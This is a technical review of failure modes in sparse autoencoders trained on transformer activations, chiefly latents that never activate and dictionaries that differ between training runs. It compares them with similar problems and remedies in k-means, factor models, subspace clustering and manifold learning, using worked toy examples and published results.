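# Failure modes of dictionary learning on transformer activations that clustering, subspace clustering and manifold learning had already described

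## The methods being compared, and what counts as anticipating a failure

Dictionary learning methods describe each data point as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers have applied them to images and other signals since the 1990s, and in the past few years to the internal states of language models, which are long vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning. For language models, they mostly use the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network with one hidden layer that rebuilds each vector from a few directions. They hope each direction will stand for something a person can name.

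SAEs have several recurring failures. Some hidden units never activate. Two training runs on the same data produce different dictionaries. One unit splits into several narrower ones when the dictionary grows, many units each cover a short stretch of one continuous quantity, and a general unit fails to activate on some cases because a more specific unit activates instead. Researchers in clustering, factor models and manifold learning encountered similar problems, in some cases decades ago. How much of their experience applies to SAEs depends on what their models have in common with an SAE, mostly in their equations.

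### Activations, directions and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, which it updates layer by layer. An activation is that vector at one layer for one token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

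$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part adds information from other tokens, giving the vector $h'_\ell$, and the MLP part transforms each token's vector on its own. Each layer only adds to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

The individual numbers in such a vector are often hard to interpret. In the hidden layer of an MLP block, each number belongs to a neuron, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. There is even less reason to read single numbers in the residual stream, because no operation there treats the coordinate axes differently from any other direction. If the whole space were rotated and the weights adjusted to match,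 the network would compute the same thing.

SAEs rest on two hypotheses about where the meaning sits instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature (a property of the input that the transformer represents) corresponds to a direction in activation space, and features that are present together add up:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $d_j$ the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ its strength. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which every concept has such a direction, from a weak one, in which only some do. The weak version has good support: simple linear classifiers can read many properties off an activation, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version is in trouble. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*,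 plotted activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours, and found curves and bent sheets. The weekdays form a ring.

The second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

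In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ on each of its neighbours. A threshold can filter out one such false reading, but when several features are present the false readings add up and exceed it, so the scheme works only while few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues connect this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.

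Researchers now disagree about whether superposition explains why neurons are polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that it was the wrong explanation for the Inception neurons, because ordinary architectural improvements made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with no change in model size or training data. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that they can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.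 These results weaken the original motive for SAEs, but they are less relevant to the residual stream, which has no neurons and is where most SAEs on larger models have been trained.

### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover the list. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use,

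$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each entry $z_j$ is a latent, and the matching column $d_j$ of $D$ is its atom. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. There are many more latents than dimensions. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, has dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "feature" for what the model represents, since a latent is what the SAE has learned and the two need not match.

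In the original version $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' strengths and pushes most of them to zero. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but small changes to the latents don't change the count, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Training also fixes every atom's length at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its latents and double all its atoms, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

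The TopK variant drops the penalty. Its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so at most $k$ latents are active. A third variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

A toy data set shows the difference. Let activations have two coordinates, the first for how French a text is and the second for how much it is about cooking. Seven texts:

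- French, nothing to do with cooking: $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(3,0)$
- about cooking, not French: $(0,1)$, $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$
- a French recipe: $(2,2)$

An SAE with the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can code the French recipe as $z=(2,2)$ and rebuild it exactly. But under an L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.4$, the best strength for the text at $(2,0)$ is 1.8, because the last 0.2 would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. Researchers call this shrinkage. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ avoids it. With $k=1$, the SAE can use only one atom, so it loses half the recipe and returns $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$.

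### The older methods in the same notation

Almost all the older methods also approximate $x$ as $Dz$, sometimes with a constant vector added. They differ in how they obtain $D$ and which codes $z$ they allow.

| Method | Columns of $D$ | Permitted $z$ | What a point receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | $K$ centres | a single 1, otherwise zeros | one label |
| Factor analysis | a few loadings shared by all points | any real numbers | coordinates in one flat subspace |
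| Mixture of factor analyzers | centres and loadings of $K$ regions | region weights that sum to 1, times local coordinates | one label, possibly blurred, and local coordinates |
| Subspace clustering | the other data points | few non-zero entries | one label |
| Locally linear embedding | the point's nearest neighbours | weights that sum to 1 | a position on one surface |
| Isomap | none (it works on distances) | none | a position on one surface |
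| Sparse coding, SAE | learned atoms | few non-zero entries, any total | a list of parts with strengths |

K-means places $K$ centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ so as to minimise the summed squared distance from each point to its nearest centre,

$$\min_{\mu}\ \sum_i \min_k \|x_i-\mu_k\|_2^2 ,$$

and it gets there by alternating between two steps: assign every point to its nearest centre, then move every centre to the mean of its points. On the six single-topic texts with $K=2$ the centres settle at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The French recipe lies exactly 2 away from both. K-means must put it in one group or the other, or else spend a third centre on it.

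Factor analysis has no groups at all. It models a point as

$$x = \mu + Wz + \varepsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Psi),$$

where $W$ has only a few columns, the loadings, and $\Psi$ is diagonal, so that each coordinate has its own independent noise. The covariance of the data is then $WW^\top+\Psi$. With one factor and equal noise on both axes, the seven texts give $\mu\approx(1.14,\,1.14)$ and a loading of about $(0.86,\,-0.86)$. That direction runs diagonally from "French" to "cooking". It describes the contrast between the two features and matches neither of them, and the French recipe, which has no share in the contrast, comes back as the mean.

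The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) puts the two methods together. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, gave each of $K$ components its own centre and its own loadings, with the density

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N\!\left(x \mid \mu_k,\ W_kW_k^\top+\Psi\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that component $k$ accounts for. Their algorithm first computes, for each point, the probability $R_k(x)$ that it came from component $k$ (its responsibility), and then refits every component to the points weighted in this way. The low-rank covariance is what makes the model affordable in high dimensions. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a component with ten loadings needs 40,960 of them, against about 8.4 million entries for a full covariance matrix. The user has to choose both the number of components and the number of loadings.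 Ghahramani and Hinton left that choice to cross-validation, meaning a comparison of likelihoods on held-out data.

On the toy data, one component lies along each axis, with centres $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Within a component, the model can describe how French a text is, which K-means could not do. The French recipe gets responsibilities of one half each, and both its local coordinates are zero because it differs from each centre only at right angles to that component's loading. Its reconstruction is therefore $\tfrac12(2,0)+\tfrac12(0,2)=(1,1)$, which describes a text half as French and half as culinary as the recipe. Responsibilities represent uncertainty about which single component produced a point, not the presence of two things at once.

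Subspace clustering drops the density and keeps the idea of several flat pieces. Bhalla and colleagues name its sparse form, which Elhamifar and Vidal published in 2013, among the roots of the SAE. The method writes each point as a sparse combination of the other points:

$$\min_{c_i}\ \|c_i\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i=Xc_i,\ \ c_{ii}=0,$$

with all the data points as columns of $X$. If the points lie in several subspaces through the origin, a point's cheapest combination tends to use only points from its own subspace. The method therefore links each point to the ones it used and cuts the resulting graph into groups. Here $(2,0)=\tfrac23(3,0)$, with no help from the cooking texts, so the two axes separate cleanly. The cheapest way to write the recipe is $\tfrac23(3,0)+\tfrac23(0,3)$. This is a correct additive description, with both parts in it. Then the last step cuts the graph and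 gives the recipe one label anyway.

Isomap (Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2000) and locally linear embedding (Roweis and Saul, 2000) are designed for data on a manifold, a curved surface of low dimension inside the larger space. Isomap connects each point to its nearest neighbours, measures distances along the shortest paths through this network, and searches for flat coordinates that reproduce those distances. With two neighbours per point, the path from $(3,0)$ to $(0,3)$ runs down one arm of the L and up the other, so its length is 5.41, compared with 4.24 for a straight line. Isomap therefore unrolls the L into a line that runs from very French texts, through faintly French and faintly culinary ones, to very culinary ones. By symmetry, the recipe lands exactly in the middle, among the texts that show the least of either feature.

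Locally linear embedding first finds weights that rebuild each point from its neighbours,

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|x_i-\sum_{j} w_{ij}x_j\Big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,$$

and then looks for low-dimensional positions that the same weights rebuild as well as possible. It writes $(2,0)$ as half of $(1,0)$ plus half of $(3,0)$, without error. For the recipe, whose nearest neighbours are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the best weights are one half each, and the result is again $(1,1)$.

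Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in 1996, lifts the restriction that the weights sum to 1. They decomposed small patches of natural images and, as Barez and colleagues recount, found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. In the non-negative form that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, set out, the problem is

$$\min_{D,\;z_i\ge 0}\ \sum_i \|x_i-Dz_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|z_i\|_1 ,$$

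with atoms of length at most 1. This is the L1 objective of the SAE. The difference lies in how one gets $z$. Sparse coding searches for the best code for every point separately, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. An SAE computes the code in one pass through its encoder, and pays with codes that can be worse than the best ones.

### One label or several parts

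Sparse coding can describe all seven texts with two atoms, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while a mixture needs a third component for the recipe. With twenty features, each independently present or absent, an additive model needs twenty atoms, but a model with one label per point needs up to $2^{20}$ components, about a million, to have one for each combination.

A drawback of additivity is that the code may not be unique. If we add a third atom, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, to the dictionary, the recipe can be coded exactly with either strength 2 on each of the first two atoms or strength 2.83 on the new one alone. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several sparse codes can represent the same observation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed, and that learning the dictionary adds to the ambiguity. In the toy case, the L1 penalty favours the merged atom, because the strengths sum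 to 2.83 rather than 4. A sparsity penalty can therefore push an additive model back towards one unit per combination.

The border between the two families is softer from the other side as well. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, who fitted MFAs to the activations of language models, write the mixture as a dictionary too:

$$x\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k+W_k\hat z_k\big),$$

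where $\hat z_k$ holds the estimated local coordinates. Collect all centres and loadings into one matrix and this is $Dz$ with $K(1+r)$ columns for $r$ loadings per component. What separates it from an SAE is the constraint that the $R_k$ sum to 1. Conversely, a TopK SAE with $k=1$ puts each point on a single ray, which amounts to a label. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with deliberately small dictionaries and low $k$ to sort the steps of a model's reasoning, and describes the result as in effect a subspace clustering method.

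Which family suits transformers better is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from concept to concept. The choice of family limits which concepts a method can isolate. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. No ReLU latent can pick out the text at $(2,0)$ alone, as a K-means centre can, because any half-plane that contains that point also contains $(1,0)$ or $(3,0)$. Hindupur and colleagues demonstrated this limit by training SAEs on Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, where flat boundaries could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) on a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one.

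TopK had a different weakness. In a second experiment, where the clusters' dimensions ranged from 6 to 126, it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension. Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, an SAE whose encoder measures distances to learned prototypes, much as K-means does, and turns them into a sparse code that sums to 1. It scored 1.0 on both the near and the far cluster. But they restricted the study to mutually exclusive concepts, for which a sum-to-one code loses nothing, and their largest test on real activations used 200 latents on DINOv2-base, an image model, with pictures from ten classes.

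Bhalla and colleagues offer a model that contains both families. In their additive mixture of manifolds an activation is

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is a small set of active concepts, $m_i$ a point on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ the map that places this manifold in activation space. Make every manifold a straight ray and the linear representation hypothesis comes back. Allow only one active concept at a time and, with flat manifolds, subspace clustering comes back. Bhalla and colleagues do not assert that real networks obey this model, and use it as a case in which they can prove things. It is useful here for the same reason, because it gives two ways for an older result to miss its target: the result may assume that each point has one active concept, or it may assume that concepts are flat.

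### Three questions for each failure

An SAE's failure nearly always resembles an older one in some way, so resemblance alone does not count as anticipation. We ask three questions about each failure.

Earlier work counts as having described a failure only if it described the same symptom in one of the models above; using the same name is not enough.

Older explanations of a failure make assumptions, such as one label per point, Gaussian factors, or an exact search for the best code. An explanation carries over to an SAE trained on a transformer's activations if the assumptions it depends on also hold there.

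Only a trial on transformer activations can show whether the earlier remedy works unchanged, works after modification, or doesn't work at all. The answer has to include the largest model and dictionary anyone has tried, because a remedy that works with 200 latents may need too much compute or be useless with a million.

The answers to these questions can differ, as the loadings of factor analysis show. For any rotation $Q$, the matrices $W$ and $WQ$ give the same covariance, since $(WQ)(WQ)^\top=WW^\top$. Two fits can therefore agree perfectly on the data and disagree on every axis, much as two SAE runs can return different dictionaries, so the answer to the first question is yes. The explanation does not carry over, because it depends on Gaussian factors, which look the same from every angle, while sparse codes do not. If the two toy atoms are rotated by 45 degrees, the text at $(2,0)$ needs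 two active latents instead of one, and one of $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ needs a negative strength, which an SAE does not permit. Disagreement between SAE runs must therefore have another cause. The remedy in factor analysis is to interpret the subspace that the axes span instead of the individual axes. Shafran and colleagues do this with their MFAs, on models of up to 8 billion parameters and with up to 32,000 components. The remedy works unchanged there because an MFA specifies which loadings belong together. A standard SAE does not specify these groups, so the remedy needs an extra step to work out which atoms form a group.

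## Units that are never used

An SAE may not use all of its latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE was therefore more than eight times the size of the middle one but had fewer than five times as many latents in use (roughly 12 million compared with 2.6 million).

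### How a latent dies

Write $a_j = w_j\cdot x + b_j$ for the pre-activation of latent $j$, its value before the ReLU, where $w_j$ is its row of encoder weights. For one activation $x$, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,\mathbf 1[a_j>0]\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j}=-2\,z_j\,(x-\hat x).$$

When a latent's pre-activation $a_j$ is negative, the gradients for its encoder weights and its atom are both zero. If $a_j$ is negative for every activation in the training data, gradient descent changes neither, and the latent stays inactive on the next pass too.

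On the seven toy texts about French and cooking, a latent with encoder weights $(-1,-1)$ and no bias is dead in this way, because no text has a negative coordinate. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also be dead even if its pre-activation is positive. Suppose $k=1$ and two latents have encoder weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A third latent with weights $(0.4,\,0.4)$ never has the largest pre-activation. Even on the French recipe at $(2,2)$, its pre-activation is only 1.6, while the other two latents each have 2.

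Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call these two cases dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK. Neither kind of latent can recover through its own gradient, but changes in other parameters can revive it. In their synthetic runs, latents dead by TopK recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the strengths of the active latents fell. Latents dead by ReLU recovered only after the SAE's shared bias moved, which took far longer, and they never recovered when Simon and colleagues froze that bias.

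Many latents are dead before training starts. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, then

$$w_j\cdot x = w_j\cdot\mu + w_j\cdot(x-\mu),$$

and only the second term depends on the input. When the mean is large compared with the variation around it, a latent that points away from the mean is negative on everything. Simon and colleagues measure this with $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. For Gaussian data and random initial weights, they derive

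$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU})=\Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C\approx4.26$ for a check on 100,000 activations. At $\gamma=1$ this gives one latent in 100,000, at $\gamma=8$ about 30%, and for very large $\gamma$ it approaches one half. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured rate. It also accounts for a puzzle: identical SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure.

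The formula does not explain the rise from 2% to 65% on Claude, because it doesn't include dictionary size and those three dictionaries shared a layer, and therefore a $\gamma$. A shortage of data per latent is a more plausible cause. Templeton and colleagues found that, as the compute budget grows, it is best to increase the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of training steps, which leaves fewer updates for the average latent.

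### Empty clusters and the older remedies

K-means can fail in a similar way. If it starts on the toy texts with centres at $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(5,5)$, every text, including the recipe, is closer to one of the first two, so the third centre has no points and no mean to move to. If the recipe joins the French group, the summed squared error settles at 7. Placing the third centre on the recipe would reduce the error to 4, but no step of the algorithm moves the unused centre there. Vector quantization compresses signals by replacing each with the nearest entry of a codebook. The algorithm that Linde, Buzo and Gray published for it in 1980 alternates the same two steps as k-means and can get stuck in the same way, with an entry whose cell (the region closest to it) contains no signals.

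An empty cluster corresponds closely to a latent that TopK never selects. In both cases, on every data point some other unit does better, and the unused unit can come back into use only if the others change. A latent that ReLU always sets to zero has no counterpart in k-means, because k-means has no threshold. If there is only one centre, it gets all the points, however far away it is.

The easiest remedy is to prevent empty clusters through the choice of starting centres. k-means++, which Arthur and Vassilvitskii published in 2007, picks a random data point as the first centre. It then draws each later centre from the data points, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If the first centre falls on $(2,0)$, the second falls on one of the three cooking texts with probability 13/16. Every centre starts on a data point, so none starts empty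 unless two points coincide.

K-SVD, a sparse coding algorithm from 2006, replaces unused atoms during training. It codes all points with the current atoms and then updates the atoms one by one. To update $d_j$, it takes only the points that use $d_j$, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and finds the single direction that best fits the remainder. If no point uses $d_j$, there is nothing to fit. K-SVD therefore replaces any atom used by too few points with the data point that the rest of the dictionary represents worst, scaled to length 1. It does the same with one of any two nearly identical atoms. The original experiments used only 50 atoms on synthetic signals and 441 on patches of face images.

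Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, have since run a faster version of K-SVD on 2.6 million activations from the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 16,384 atoms. Their results were competitive with SAEs on most measures. This shows that K-SVD's alternating updates work at this scale, but the benchmark comparisons don't isolate how much replacing unused atoms contributes. Many of the learned atoms were almost perfectly aligned with another atom, even though the second replacement rule was meant to remove such near-duplicates.

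*SMEM Algorithm for Mixture Models* (Ueda, Nakano and colleagues, 1998) describes a broader version of the problem, in which a mixture model has too many components in one part of the space and too few in another part far away. The usual fitting algorithm can't move a component from one to the other, because the fit would get worse on the way. The SMEM method instead merges two components with similar responsibilities and splits a third that fits its local data badly, so the total number stays the same. It then refits the model and keeps the change if the likelihood has risen. Otherwise, it tries the next candidates. The paper applies the method to Gaussian mixtures and MFAs. An SAE with dead latents needs only the split, because it already has spare units.

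### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Anthropic's resampling, from 2023, is close to K-SVD's replacement rule with the random draw of k-means++ added. At four points during training it does the following:

1. Find the latents that were inactive over the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on about 819,000 activations, and draw one activation for each dead latent with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
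3. Make the drawn activation, scaled to length 1, the latent's new atom. Point the encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the usual length, and set the latent's bias to zero.
4. Reset the optimizer's running averages for everything that changed.

K-SVD has no encoder, so it replaces only the atom, whereas resampling must also reset the latent's encoder parameters. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on one layer of SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, runs that resampled latents but kept their old activation thresholds became partly or fully unstable. None of the runs that also reset the thresholds collapsed.

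On a one-layer transformer, resampling dead latents gave better results than leaving them alone or giving them fresh random weights, but it caused jumps in the loss, and training diverged if it happened too often. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) resampled four times per run for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, which had up to 131,072 latents. These baselines generally had few dead latents, no more than the TopK SAEs the paper proposed.

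For the TopK SAEs they used two other measures. At the start of training they set each latent's encoder weights parallel to its atom. During training they added an auxiliary loss. Let $e=x-\hat x$ be the error of the SAE, and let $\hat e$ be a reconstruction of that error from the 512 or so dead latents with the highest pre-activations. The loss is then

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|e-\hat e\|_2^2,\qquad \alpha\approx\tfrac{1}{32}.$$

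The second term gives dead latents a gradient towards whatever the living ones miss, for about 10% more compute.

The auxiliary loss suits an additive model better than copying a data point does. Suppose the toy SAE has a working French atom and one dead latent. Its squared errors are 1, 4 and 9 on the three cooking texts and 4 on the French recipe. Resampling would pick the recipe about one time in seven and create the merged atom $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which later training would have to separate into its two parts. The auxiliary loss works on the errors instead, and all four, including the recipe's, point along the cooking axis.

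| Source | SAE trained on | Latents | Dead without the fix | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2 million | up to 90% | almost none |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | – | 7% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini text embeddings, 64 latents active | 9,216 | 29% | 0.4% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini text embeddings, 128 latents active | 9,216 | 14% | 2% |

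The Gemini figures come from *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, and are averages over three runs with wide error margins. Dead latents are harder to eliminate in very sparse SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that with few active latents, the auxiliary loss took much longer to eliminate the dead ones, and in some runs it never eliminated them all.

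The auxiliary loss passes the dead latents through a ReLU before using them, so a latent with a negative pre-activation on every input still gets no gradient. On a layer of the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that about 75% of latents were dead without any remedy and about 25% with the auxiliary loss. Subtracting the mean activation beforehand kept the share of dead latents near zero, and a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents recovered more known biological concepts than an uncentred one of 8,192. Centring failed in one of the models tested, the genomic model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance. About 58% of its latents stayed dead until the researchers equalized the variance across directions.

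Centring also has a precedent in the K-SVD experiments on images, which reserved one fixed atom for a patch's average brightness and so left all the other atoms with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues initialised their bias to the geometric median of the data, so the 7% of units they found unused on GPT-4 is a result that already includes a form of centring.

That SAE had about 15 million living latents, more than the 34-million-latent dictionary on Claude had. These two, both from 2024, appear to be the largest dictionaries with published dead fractions. More recent suites have tended to cover more layers rather than use wider dictionaries. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The millions in the title are totals across SAEs. In Qwen3-1.7B,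 one 65,000-latent SAE at each of 84 sites makes about 5.5 million latents. They judge these SAEs by reconstruction and by how well the model performs on the reconstructed activations, neither of which shows how many latents are idle.

### Rare features that look dead

Each pass of K-means covers all the data, so an empty cluster is known to have no points, and its centre can be moved without increasing the error. SAEs are trained on a stream of tokens, and a latent is called "dead" if it has been inactive within some window. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from a window of 10 million. It would still occur about 400 times in the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run, so a latent could have learned it and still be counted as dead most of the time.

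K-SVD's replacement rule rested on the assumption that all atoms are about equally important, but Gao and colleagues found that the frequencies of latents in language models span several orders of magnitude. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts get their own latents only in larger dictionaries, so the problem grows with dictionary size. Some of the 65% on Claude may therefore be working latents for very rare things, though nobody has shown how many.

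The limited evidence suggests that most rarely active latents do not represent meaningful features. In Anthropic's one-layer experiments, the latents active on about one token in 10 million formed a separate group, and almost none of them had a recognizable meaning. In a replication outside Anthropic, more than half of all latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, and a single input activated 95% of them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data with known features, likewise found that many latents counted as dead at high sparsity activated occasionally, and attributes them to poor local optima.

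Resampling erases whatever a latent had learned, while the auxiliary loss changes the latent gradually. Gao and colleagues suggest that the loss's small weight may let latents survive even if they activate less often than the nominal limit of once in 10 million tokens. A longer window protects rarer features but leaves useless latents idle for longer. Anthropic's window for resampling was about 100 million activations, ten times as long as the one Gao and colleagues used.

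## Runs that disagree about the features

A latent that activates often and has an obvious meaning may still be missing from another SAE trained on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of the language model Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

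Latents have no natural order, so one has to match them across the two dictionaries before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent of one SAE with a different latent of the other so that the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is as high as possible. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. Adding more runs found partners for more latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no partner in any of the other eight.

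Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and that description predicted its activations with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two latents had a similarity of 0.10. On average, though, latents found in more runs were easier to explain.

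Other groups have made the same comparison using different methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. They found that 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and 10% in at most 5%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three runs per setting on the smaller Pythia-70m. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs, which they measured by averaging the similarity of all paired atoms.

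| Source | Model and number of latents | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | same partner and similarity of at least 0.7, for atoms and encoder weights | 42% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | same rule | 30% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | similar atom in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% of latents |
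| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 | similar atom in both of two other runs | 64% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | average similarity of paired atoms | 0.80 |

An average of 0.80 is compatible with a sizeable minority of latents having no real counterpart, so the figures conflict less than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows and as more latents are active at once, and rises with longer training. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of those SAEs are weak evidence that training converges.

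Reconstruction error hardly shows whether runs disagree about the features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of their latents strictly matched one of its latents. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

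### Bad solutions and equivalent solutions

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary learned from a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one learned from all of it as the data grow. They assume that training approaches the best solution and that this solution is unique. A better optimizer could in principle help runs agree when training stops at a worse solution, but not when several solutions are equally good.

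K-means shows how training can stop at a worse solution. With three centres on the seven toy texts about French and cooking, it can settle with one centre on the French texts, one on the cooking texts and one on the recipe, for a summed squared error of 4. From other starting points it settles at $(2,0)$, $(0,1.5)$ and $(1,2.5)$, with an error of 5 and the recipe grouped with the text at $(0,3)$. Moving that text to the group of the other cooking texts would lead to the better solution, but K-means leaves it in place because $(0,3)$ is closer to $(1,2.5)$ than to $(0,1.5)$. The usual remedy is to run K-means from many starting points and keep the run with the lowest error. There appears to be no published test of this on SAEs, and the results on Gemma suggest that the loss would be a poor guide to which dictionary to keep.

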